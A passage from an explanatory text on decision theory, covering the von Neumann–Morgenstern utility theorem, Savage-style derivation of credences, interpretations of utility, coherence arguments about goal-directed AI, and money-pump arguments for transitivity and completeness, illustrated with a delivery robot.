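Only one such probability exists, because a higher chance of *b* would make the gamble better than *o*, and a lower chance would make it worse. The utility of *b* is 1 and the utility of *w* is 0, and any outcome that ties with one of them has the same utility. If the robot is indifferent between a late parcel for certain and a gamble with an 85% chance of delivery on time and a 15% chance of no delivery, the utility of a late parcel is 0.85.

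We can now replace each outcome of any lottery with its equivalent gamble. For example, suppose the robot could also send the parcel by a ferry that gives a 50% chance of delivery on time, a 40% chance of late delivery and a 10% chance of no delivery. We replace late delivery with [0.85]. By independence, the robot is indifferent to this change, since the rest of the lottery stays the same. If there were more outcomes to replace, we would replace them one at a time, and by transitivity the agent would be indifferent between the original lottery and the final one.

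The new lottery has a gamble as one of its prizes, so we reduce it to its final probabilities. The ferry delivers on time in half of all cases, and the gamble that replaced late delivery adds 85% of a further 40%. The total is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.84, so the ferry is exactly as good as [0.84]. In general, a lottery L that gives *o*₁ with probability *p*₁, *o*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on becomes a gamble whose chance of *b* is

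*p*₁ × *u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*(*o*₂) + …

This is the formula for expected utility, so L ∼ [EU(L)].

Of two lotteries, the agent prefers the one with the higher translated chance of *b*, which is the one with the higher expected utility. This completes the proof. The robot, for example, ranks the 0.9 bridge first, then the long road at 0.85 and the ferry at 0.84.

The average comes from the ordinary arithmetic of probabilities rather than from an axiom about averages, because each utility is itself the probability of getting the best outcome in an equivalent gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had proved too much, given that many people had questioned the use of expectations. They answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They had shown that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms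 has such a utility.

The proof needs changes when there are infinitely many outcomes, as in the St Petersburg game, because there may be no best or worst outcome. In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a more general theorem that covers such cases. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) and *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) give proofs of the original theorem that a computer can check line by line. The mathematics is therefore not in serious doubt, and critics of expected utility have to reject an axiom or question what the theorem means.

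### Measuring a utility

The proof also shows how to measure the robot's utilities. We offer it the long road or the bridge, and vary the chance that the bridge is open. Suppose it takes the long road when the chance is 0.5 and again when it is 0.75, but takes the bridge when the chance is 0.875. So its utility for late delivery lies between 0.75 and 0.875. If we keep trying the midpoint of the remaining range, seven choices in all narrow the range to 0.844–0.852.

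So a utility of 0.85 means that the robot would accept up to a 15% risk of losing the parcel to avoid delivering it an hour late. It does not measure how pleased anyone is with a late parcel. Once we know this utility, we can predict the robot's choice between any two lotteries over its three outcomes, including ones we have never offered it, such as the ferry. The axioms matter most here, because if the robot's preferences violated them, we might be unable to infer anything about the ferry from the choices we had observed.

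Von Neumann and Morgenstern give an example with drinks. A man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We offer him a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, its utility is above the midpoint between the other two, so he prefers coffee to milk by more than he prefers tea to coffee. We can infer this from his choice without asking him to judge the size of either preference.

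This method works only if we know what probabilities the agent uses. Suppose the robot takes the bridge only when its engineers put the chance that the bridge is open at 0.9 or more. It may value late delivery at 0.9, or it may value it at 0.85 and think the engineers slightly overestimate the chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the problem by treating probabilities as long-run frequencies instead of personal estimates. They also mentioned that one could derive probabilities and utilities together. Frank Ramsey had sketched a way to do this in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage published a full theorem in 1954. Savage's agent ranks acts whose results depend on facts it does not know, such as whether the bridge is open. Preferences that satisfy his axioms determine both the agent's credences and its utilities.

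### Scale and zero point

We chose 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, but other numbers would also work. If we multiply the robot's utilities by 200 and subtract 100, every expected utility changes in the same way, so the lotteries stay in the same order. Squaring the utilities can change their order, as the table shows.

| | On time | No delivery | Late (the long road) | Bridge, 90% open | Bridge, 80% open |
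|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Times 200, minus 100 | 100 | −100 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Squared | 1 | 0 | 0.7225 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With either the original utilities or those in the second row, the robot takes the bridge when it is open 90% of the time and the long road when the bridge is open only 80% of the time. With the squared utilities, it takes the bridge in both cases, because squaring lowers the long road's utility from 0.85 to 0.7225, which is less than the bridge's expected utility even when that is 0.8. Squaring keeps the outcomes in the same order, so it would not affect a robot that only chose between certain outcomes. When there is risk, however, the squared utilities describe a robot with different preferences, one that would accept a nearly 28% chance of finding the bridge closed to save an hour.

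If *u* represents an agent's preferences, then so does *v* = *a* × *u* + *c*, where *a* is any positive number and *c* is any number. No other utilities do. To see why, suppose a second set of utilities also represents the robot's preferences, and rescale them so that delivery on time is worth 1 and no delivery is worth 0. The robot is indifferent between a late parcel and [0.85], so the two must have the same expected utility. The expected utility of [0.85] is 0.85, so the rescaled utility of a late parcel is also 0.85. The same argument applies to every other outcome.

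Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare utility to temperature. People could tell that one body was warmer than another long before they could say by how much. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units. 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, so it means nothing to say that one is twice as hot as the other. Likewise, it is a mistake to say that a late parcel is 85% as good as one on time, since on the second scale it has 70% of the utility. We can still compare differences, because on both scales the gap between no delivery and late delivery is 17/3 times the gap between late and on-time delivery.

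### Aversion to risk

Most people would rather have a million dollars than toss a coin for two million or nothing, although the two have the same expected value in money. The theorem allows this because utility need not be proportional to money.

Suppose Ben's utility for a sum of money is its square root, as Cramer suggested. A ticket that is equally likely to pay £100 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. Since √25 is also 5, the ticket is worth £25 to Ben, though on average it pays £50. He would swap it for £30. The first £25 adds 5 to his utility, and he would need another £75 to add 5 more. The graph of his utility against money rises steeply at first and then flattens.

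Economists call people like Ben risk averse. Someone whose utility graph is a straight line is risk neutral and values the ticket at £50. Someone whose utility is the square of the amount of money is risk seeking. For her, the ticket's expected utility is 5,000, so it is worth about £71.

Bernoulli used this kind of curve to explain insurance. A merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is only 500. If his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, he should insure the goods if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles. Someone with the same kind of utility and more than about 14,243 rubles would gain by selling him the insurance. Both gain because a given loss matters less to a richer person.

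Bernoulli also concluded that anyone who stakes any part of his fortune on a fair bet acts irrationally. The theorem doesn't support this, because it sets no condition on the shape of the utility curve. The textbook on computational agents describes Chris, who has $29 and really wants a toy that costs $30. Chris would stake $9 against $1 on the toss of a fair coin. If he lost, he could still buy his second choice for $20, and if he won, he could buy the $30 toy. The bet loses $4 on average, but he has good reason to take it.

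An agent that satisfies the axioms can be averse to risk in money, parcels or anything else its outcomes describe, but not in utility. It is indifferent between an outcome with a utility of 0.5 and an even chance of outcomes with utilities of 1 and 0, because that indifference defines the utility of 0.5. Some people care about risk in ways that no utility curve can represent. They break the axiom of independence, and a later section considers whether that makes them irrational.

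### What does not follow

A robot that only looks up its route in a table can make the same choices as one that calculates utilities, so the theorem does not show that agents calculate them. The next section discusses how much describing an agent as an expected-utility maximizer tells us about it.

The theorem also doesn't show that agents are selfish. An outcome can include anything the agent cares about, and the outcomes in our example concern the customer's parcel, not the robot. A person who gives most of her income to strangers can have preferences among gambles affecting other people's welfare that satisfy all four axioms.

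Satisfying the axioms does not make an agent's goals good either. Suppose a saboteur reverses the robot's preferences, so that no delivery is worth 1, late delivery 0.15 and delivery on time 0. When the bridge is open 90% of the time, the robot takes the long road, because the bridge's 10% chance of no delivery is worth only 0.1, less than the 0.15 for late delivery. When the bridge is open 80% of the time, it takes the bridge. Both choices are the opposite of the ones it made before, but it still satisfies the axioms.

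Finally, the theorem gives us no way to compare the utilities of different agents, as von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves emphasised. Suppose two robots need the same charger, and the first would gain 0.15 by using it and the second 0.3, each on its own scale. We can't conclude from these figures that the second should have the charger, because we could multiply all the first robot's utilities by ten, making its gain 1.5, and describe its preferences just as accurately. Giving both robots a scale from 0 to 1 would assume that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for both, which would be hard to defend if the first robot were carrying insulin and the second were carrying leaflets.

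## What an expected-utility representation says about an agent

The expected-utility model represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as utilities. In this model, an instrumentally rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility. New evidence about the bridge should change the probability the delivery robot assigns to the bridge being open, but not the utility it assigns to delivering a parcel late.

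Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only instrumental rationality, because their lotteries already contain the probabilities. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that a lottery attaches probabilities directly to outcomes and leaves out the states of the world that lead to them, such as an open bridge. One robot may have got a probability of 0.9 from years of records, while another had it fixed in its memory at the factory. Both face the same lottery, and the axioms don't favour either robot. To infer a robot's beliefs from its preferences, we need a theorem about bets with no given probabilities.

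### Deriving credences from preferences

Ramsey's method of 1926 starts with something the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose the robot prefers on-time delivery to no delivery, but doesn't mind whether it gets on-time delivery on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. It must then think heads and tails equally likely. We can now use the coin to measure utilities, because an outcome that is exactly as good as an even chance of two others lies halfway between them. Finally, we look for a certain outcome that is exactly as good as taking the bridge. If this is a parcel half an hour late, and its utility turns out to be 0.9, then

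*c*(open) = (*u*(half an hour late) − *u*(no delivery)) / (*u*(on time) − *u*(no delivery)) = 0.9

Ramsey's method assumes that the robot already chooses by expected utility. Savage derived that assumption from axioms about *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. We can find out which of two events the robot thinks is more likely by offering it the same prize on either one. If it would rather bet on the bridge being open than on a fair die landing on anything but six, its credence that the bridge is open is above 5/6. Finer comparisons eventually narrow that credence to a single number.

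Savage's axioms require the robot's preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state must not affect which act the robot prefers, a condition close to independence. The robot must also rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the prize. There must be enough states to divide them into events as improbable as we like. Savage also assumes that the robot has preferences among all acts, including one that delivers the parcel on time even in a state where an earthquake has destroyed the customer's street.

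In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found an easier proof by allowing the prizes of such bets to be spins of a wheel with known chances. We first measure the robot's utilities with the wheel, as von Neumann and Morgenstern would. We then find the chance of on-time delivery on the wheel that the robot considers exactly as good as taking the bridge. If that chance is 90%, the robot's credence that the bridge is open is 0.9. This method needs fewer states than Savage's, but the agent must accept the wheel's stated chances and rank lotteries in the same order in every state.

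Mongin (2018) observes that Savage's concept of probability, like Ramsey's, rests on the model of betting. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory without bets. In their theory, the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, given the proposition. "I take the bridge" is one such proposition, so the robot needn't have preferences about impossible deliveries after earthquakes. But its preferences may no longer determine its credences. Unless their utilities have no upper or lower limit, two agents can rank every proposition in the same order and still disagree about how likely the bridge is to be open. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*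 (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) describes how Richard Bradley nevertheless uses the theory to reorganise the whole field and to judge whether other versions of expected utility theory demand too much.

### Different beliefs, same choices

Agents with quite different credences can make the same choices if they also differ in some other way. This is true even though Savage's theorem appears to do better, by giving only one set of credences for each set of preferences.

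Suppose the bridge closes only when the river floods, and most customers leave town during a flood. A second robot thinks the bridge is as likely to be closed as open, but cares nine times as much about deliveries when it is open. We can represent this by multiplying all the original utilities by 1.8 if the bridge is open and by 0.2 if it is closed:

- Bridge: 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9
- Long road: 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.85

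These are the first robot's figures, and the two robots would also agree about every other act. The second robot satisfies Savage's axioms, since it ranks the outcomes in the same order whether or not there is a flood. Savage's theorem would therefore assign it a credence of 0.9, although its actual credence is 0.5. Giving both robots new evidence wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they will keep making the same choices if they conditionalise. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) suggests that people may well have utilities that depend on the state in this way.

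Suppose a third robot has a credence of 0.81 that the bridge is open and 0.01 that it is closed, and weights each outcome by the square root of its credence. The square roots are 0.9 and 0.1, so it too values the bridge at 0.9 and the long road at 0.85. Its credences add up to 0.82, but nobody could make a Dutch book against it, because it would pay 90p and 10p for the two £1 tickets. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that credences that break the rules of probability can fit the same preferences if we also change the decision rule. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that fits the same preferences even with negative or infinite credences.

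This is a problem for a popular argument for probabilism. The argument is that an agent's preferences ought to satisfy Savage's axioms, and any agent whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as having probabilistic credences, so agents ought to have probabilistic credences. Meacham and Weisberg object that this shows only that agents ought to be *representable* in that way. The argument also needs the assumption that the credences in the representation are the agent's own. Christensen tried to replace this assumption with a norm, that an agent ought to prefer staking a prize on whatever it thinks is more likely. But the robot with credences of 0.81 and 0.01 obeys this norm too.

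Zynda responded that only the order of an agent's credences is real, so 0.9 and 0.81 are two ways of writing down the same state of mind. But then we couldn't say that someone thinks one thing is *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident than another. Meacham and Weisberg argue that we need such claims to explain behaviour. If you had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you would decide at once. You would probably take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, and a natural explanation is that your credences in those two claims are much closer together.

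The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reply that the best explanation of preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms seems to be that the agent has the beliefs and desires in the expected-utility representation. This is a good reply to the square-root example, because the unusual rule and the unusual credences cancel out, and positing them explains nothing further. It is less convincing for the robot that cares less about deliveries during floods, since that attitude is sensible. We would have to find out where the customers were, or look inside the robot. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, would rather start with credences that we can justify by their accuracy and use them to work out what an agent should prefer.

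### Summary or cause?

We can also ask whether utilities are really in the agent. The robot's 0.85 could be just a summary of its preferences, or it could be a state of the robot that helps cause them, as a desire might. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these the behaviouristic and mentalistic interpretations, and notes that economists typically adopt the first and philosophers the second.

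If utilities are summaries, the robot has its preference for the bridge first, and we choose numbers to fit. It doesn't prefer the bridge *because* 0.9 is greater than 0.85. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* contrasts this with Peterson's 2004 approach, in which the agent starts with probabilities and utilities and derives its preferences among acts from them. An engineer who writes a table of utilities into a robot's program follows Peterson's order, and those utilities help cause what the robot does. If the engineer changes the entry for late delivery, the robot's choices will change wherever lateness matters. A robot that only looks up its route has no such entry, so only the summary reading can be true of it.

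Meacham and Weisberg compare the summary to describing a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk. They also imagine that Holmes is hit on the head and wakes with Moriarty's beliefs and desires but his own preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he prefers to keep her safe and acts accordingly. Savage's theorem would still assign him his old credences and utilities. Davidson or Dennett would probably deny that this is possible, because Holmes's supposed beliefs and desires would no longer make sense of his behaviour. But this objection requires a theory of what beliefs and desires are, which the theorem does not supply.

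The summary reading also makes it too easy to maximise utility. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but wouldn't make the same trip to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they take pleasure in proportionally large bargains. But if we always explain choices this way, utility becomes, in Meacham and Weisberg's words, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". Nobody whose choices fit the axioms could then fail to do what they most wanted. On the mentalistic reading, we can say that these shoppers want to save money and time, and that a habit of thinking in percentages gets in the way.

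Okasha accordingly prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how agents choose, but he argues that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they *ought* to choose. One reason to agree is that the theorem justifies averaging only for numbers defined by an agent's preferences among gambles. Suppose a brain scanner could measure how much Ben, from the previous section, would enjoy £25, £100 or nothing. His enjoyment would be a real mental state, but it wouldn't follow that he ought to maximise its average. He might reasonably accept a lower average to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want decision theory to explain choices by beliefs and desires should adopt the behavioural reading of preference.

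Some predictions don't depend on which reading is right. A summary of the robot's preferences is enough to predict that it will choose the long road over the ferry, as long as those preferences stay the same. To predict what it will do after damage or retraining, we have to know what produces the preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises something

So far, the outcomes have been things like late and on-time parcels. If we instead treat an entire history of the world as a single outcome, we can describe any system whatever as an expected-utility maximiser. The AI researcher Rohin Shah uses the example of a robot that constantly twitches, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. To write its utility function, we only need to know what it would do in every situation:

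*U*(history) = 1 if the robot does exactly what it would do at every step, and 0 otherwise

Twitching guarantees the robot a utility of 1, and anything else would carry some chance of 0, so the robot maximises expected utility however unpredictable its surroundings are. The same construction works for Shah's other examples, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A" and one that follows a long list of randomly generated actions. It also works for the delivery robot. If the robot takes the bridge, we assign 1 to histories in which it takes the bridge, and if it takes the long road, we write a different function.

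Shah adds that the twitching robot might be intelligent. It could have an accurate model of the world and of what its actions would lead to, without this model ever affecting what it does. We would then learn nothing about its beliefs from its utility function, however accurate they were. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from the axioms.

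The axioms exclude so little here because they restrict choices only when the same outcome appears in more than one of them. A man who always chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea has cyclical preferences if the tea he accepts in the first choice is the same outcome as the tea he refuses in the last. If outcomes are whole histories, the first tea is "tea, having turned down coffee" and the second is "tea, having turned down cocoa". No outcome appears twice, so there is no cycle. We could in principle test his preferences among gambles on these histories, but we can't give him a history in which he has just turned down coffee unless he was offered coffee.

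We also have to know how a system behaves before we can write a utility function over its histories, so we can't use that function to predict anything. With utilities of 1, 0.85 and 0, we could say beforehand that the delivery robot would rank the ferry below the long road, but a utility function over histories could be written to fit either choice. To make a prediction, we must restrict which outcomes count as different or which utility functions are allowed.

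### When are two outcomes different?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson notes that if we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we liked, any sequence of choices would be compatible with the axioms. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. John Broome defended a similar principle in 1991.

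Suppose a woman prefers staying at home to going to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. She explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when she could be climbing a mountain. On Gustafsson's principle, she may treat cowardly and non-cowardly ways of staying at home as different outcomes, because it is rational to care about cowardice. She may not distinguish them just by which trip she turned down. Since she prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, we can predict that she will prefer staying at home to mountaineering whenever staying wouldn't be cowardly. If she still chose the mountain then, her preferences really would be cyclical. Similarly, if there is no good reason to care which drink one has turned down, the man who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa should choose tea over cocoa.

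To apply the principle, though, we must already know what it is rational to care about. If no goal is irrational, the twitching robot can care about twitching for its own sake, and the principle doesn't rule out its utility function. If some goals are irrational, the principle adds a judgement about goals that decision theorists usually try to avoid. It also isn't designed to predict what machines will do, which would require knowing which differences a machine responds to, whether or not it would be rational to care about them.

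Baccelli and Mongin doubt that such principles can rescue the axioms from apparent counterexamples. They discuss the economist Amartya Sen's case of a guest who takes the medium piece of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. This violates the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. We could say instead that she chose the second-largest piece each time. The rule then holds, but only because we have described the options so that the smaller set is no longer part of the larger one.

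Baccelli and Mongin think we should judge a redescription by developing it into a proper theory and seeing what follows. If the guest always takes the second-largest piece, we can predict which of four pieces she will take, but we base this prediction on what we know about her manners, not on the axioms. They conclude that even a well-developed theory defends the axioms against Sen's examples only trivially.

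### Simple utilities and states of the world

We could also require the utility function to be simple. This would rule out the robot that follows a long random list of actions, because its utility function would have to contain the whole list. If three numbers explain a year of the delivery robot's choices, we have some reason to expect that they will explain its choices next year. Shah thinks that an agent that maximises the expectation of an explicitly stored utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be relatively simple to be stored. But requiring simplicity wouldn't rule out the twitching robot, because its utility function, "1 for each twitch", is even shorter than the delivery robot's.

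*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to measure a related idea. It focuses on *sparse* reward functions, which give almost no reward except in a few situations. An agent often has to plan several steps ahead to do well on such a function. The proposed measure compares how likely a policy is to result from two procedures. The first chooses a random reward function, preferably a sparse one, and finds a near-optimal policy for it. The second picks a policy at random. A policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is to come from the first procedure relative to the second.

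To test this, they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. They computed optimal policies for half of them, chose policies at random for the other half, and trained a program to tell the two apart. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies that the program rated as more goal-directed did this less often, and moved through states from which they could reach more other states. So if we know only that a system is close to optimal for some reward of this kind, we can predict that it will probably keep moving and pass through states from which it can reach many others. This is only a statistical tendency in very small environments, and a system whose goal was to stay where it was would be an exception.

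A stricter option is to allow utilities only over states of the world, where a state is a snapshot of how things are at one time. This excludes the twitching robot in most cases. If it preferred having its arm up or down, it would hold it in that position. Constant movement could be best for it only if it didn't care where its arm was. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything and still maximise its utility, so we also need evidence that the system has some strict preferences, such as using up battery power to bring about one state instead of another.

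With this restriction, we can predict how a system will deal with obstacles. If the delivery robot's utility depends on where the parcel is, it should look for another route when we close the bridge, and it should be indifferent between two routes that lead to the same state. If we tied down the arm of the twitching robot, it would keep sending the same signals to its motor.

But we often care about more than the final state. A snapshot of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't show whether the robot trampled someone's garden on the way or broke a promise to another customer. Shah argues that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have one. We could add a record of such harms to each snapshot. But if we recorded everything the robot had ever done, each state would contain a whole history, and we could again describe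 the twitching robot as maximising its utility.

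## Are complete and transitive preferences required?

No utility function can represent a man who always chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, because the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. We can still call him an agent and predict what he will drink, so an argument against his preferences needs a further reason. Philosophers usually argue that someone could exploit these preferences to take his money. They have made a similar argument for completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss more easily.

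### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson begins *Money-Pump Arguments* with a new professor in a dean's office in 1955. She has contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is a lot of money. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

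She could avoid this if she knew what was coming. Suppose the dean announces the three swaps in advance and, for simplicity, charges only for the last. Let A− be contract A with $20 less. The professor can use *backward induction*, which means predicting her later choices and using those predictions to make her earlier ones. If she held B, she would pay $20 to get A back, since she prefers A− to B. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A− in the end. She prefers C to A−, so she would keep C. Knowing this, she swaps A for C and then stops. She has paid nothing and has a contract she prefers to her first one.

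Foresight does not protect her if the dean makes his offers in a different order, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her alone with contract A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C. The meeting ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
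|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to keep A | A− | she will end up with B | pays, since she prefers A− to B |
| Swap A for B | B | she will end up with C | accepts, since she prefers B to C |
| Swap A for C | C | she keeps A | accepts, since she prefers C to A |

We can work out what she will do by reading the table from the bottom. She would accept C if she reached that offer, so she would accept B to avoid ending up with C, and she therefore pays $20 to avoid ending up with B. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If her preferences would stay the same with a penny more or less in every option, the dean can add earlier offers until she pays over $1,000,000.

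Backward induction often relies on the doubtful assumption that an agent would still choose sensibly after making a mistake and would trust herself to do so. The Upfront Money Pump does not need this assumption. Suppose the professor could reach the offer of C without having made a mistake. She would accept C, and she would have known this when the dean offered her B, so refusing B was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the offer of B without a mistake. She would accept B, and she would have known this when the dean asked for $20, so refusing to pay was a mistake, which is again a contradiction. By her own preferences, she therefore cannot refuse the first offer without making a mistake.

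### What the argument assumes

To conclude that cyclical preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs six assumptions:

1. A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without a mistake.
2. If it prefers one thing to another, there is some small price at which it would still prefer it.
3. What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, and not on those the agent has already turned down.
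4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
5. Someone could actually make this series of offers.
6. If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Without the assumption about prices, the professor could avoid being exploited by never being willing to pay for anything. Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter that few people meet such a dean. Gustafsson makes this assumption because he thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. This is plausible as a claim about rationality, but it would not help us predict what agents are like, since an agent that never meets an exploiter loses nothing by having cyclical preferences.

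The third assumption is the most controversial. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute" agents, who make a plan and carry it out even if they would later prefer not to. A resolute professor could plan to refuse everything and keep A. But when the dean offered her C, she would have to turn it down even though she preferred it to A and had nothing else to wait for. If she refused to pay and then accepted B, she would have chosen B over A−, which she likes better. Every way of avoiding the loss requires her to act against one of her preferences, which is why the argument against cycles is strong.

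### Transitivity without a cycle

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that do not form a cycle like the professor's. Suppose a woman cares only about how her coffee tastes. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the options in each pair. Transitivity then requires her to be indifferent between one lump and three, but she can taste that difference and prefers three.

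We can turn these preferences into a cycle by charging a penny for the second lump and another penny for the third. She prefers one free lump to two lumps for a penny, and two lumps for a penny to three for twopence, because each time she would be paying an extra penny for a difference she can't taste. But if the sweeter taste of three lumps is worth more than twopence to her, she prefers three lumps for twopence to one free lump, which puts her in the same position as the professor.

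This argument assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two things, the smallest charge will settle the choice. Gustafsson admits that this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity, so he gives another argument that uses gambles. Suppose a wheel stops on red, white or blue.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
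| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Gamble 1 gives her a better cup than gamble 2 if the wheel stops on blue, and a cup she likes just as much if it stops on any other colour, so it seems she should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. If the colours are equally likely, she could reply that she is indifferent between the three gambles because they all give her the same chance of each cup. But she would then have to deny that a gamble is better if its outcome is never worse and sometimes better, and that denial is harder to believe than the claim that her preferences are irrational.

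These arguments do not cover someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle, and Gustafsson needs a separate argument for completeness to rule them out. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, thinks they are rational. He argues that rationality does not require completeness, and therefore does not require transitivity. He thinks it requires only Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. This forbids any circle of options in which the agent considers each at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The professor and the coffee drinker both have such a circle.

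### A money pump for gaps

Suppose Nia can work as a vet in Cardiff or as a music teacher in Lisbon, and prefers neither job to the other. An extra £100 a year for the vet's job would not make her prefer it, so she has a preferential gap and is not indifferent. This small-improvement test matters because a gap that disappeared at the slightest change would be no different in practice from indifference. As Gustafsson notes, replacing all of an agent's indifferences with gaps of that kind would not make the agent easier to exploit.

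Completeness forbids gaps in Nia's preferences, but she need not have ranked every pair of jobs in advance. Gustafsson compares her to a calculator, which can work out any sum we enter without storing every answer. The question is whether she must reach a ranking whenever she compares two things.

Let A be the vet's job, B the music job, and A− the vet's job with £100 less a year. Nia has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B, but she prefers A to A−. She has A and knows she can swap it for B, then swap B for A−.

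| Choice between A and B | Choice between B and A− | Result |
|---|---|---|
| keeps A | does not arise | A |
| swaps A for B | keeps B | B |
| swaps A for B | swaps B for A− | A− |

Nia doesn't prefer A to B, so her preferences allow her to make each swap. If she makes both, she has given up £100 a year for nothing. But her preferences don't make her do this, as the professor's did, because she could just as well stop at A or B. It would also be a poor way for an exploiter to make money, since she might keep B.

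To force her to pay, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution: an agent should not pass up an option for a later choice that could leave her with something worse and couldn't leave her with anything better. Suppose Nia has A and can pay £100 a year to stop further offers. If she refuses, she can pay £200 to stop them. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for B, and if she still refuses, she can swap A for B−, the music job with £100 less.

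At the last offer, she might keep the vet's job (A) or take B−. By precaution, she should therefore accept the music job (B) when it is offered earlier, because B− is worse than B and A is no better than B. So when she can pay £200, she is choosing between A with £200 less and B. If she has a gap between these too, she might choose either. She should therefore pay £100 at the start to avoid the risk of paying £200. She ends up with A−, though she could have kept A for free.

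### Thornley's policy

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that people can safely switch off, answers that an agent can adopt a policy of never settling for an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. He repeats this answer in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay against gaps by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

If Nia follows this policy, she can swap A for B, but she will then refuse A− because she has turned down A. In the longer series, she will not pay £200 once she has refused to pay £100, and she will not take B− once she has refused B. She can therefore pay nothing and end up with either A or B.

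The policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she uses backward induction. Suppose the policy forbids Y because she turned down X, which she prefers to Y. If she prefers Y to another option Z, then by transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so the policy forbids Z too. The policy therefore never permits an option that she likes less than one it forbids. It could still fail if it forbade every remaining option, but she would have foreseen this and taken the last option it allowed.

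The professor cannot use the policy because her preferences are not transitive. Once she has refused to pay $20, under the policy she may not take B, which she likes less than A−. Refusing B then rules out taking C, and refusing C rules out keeping A.

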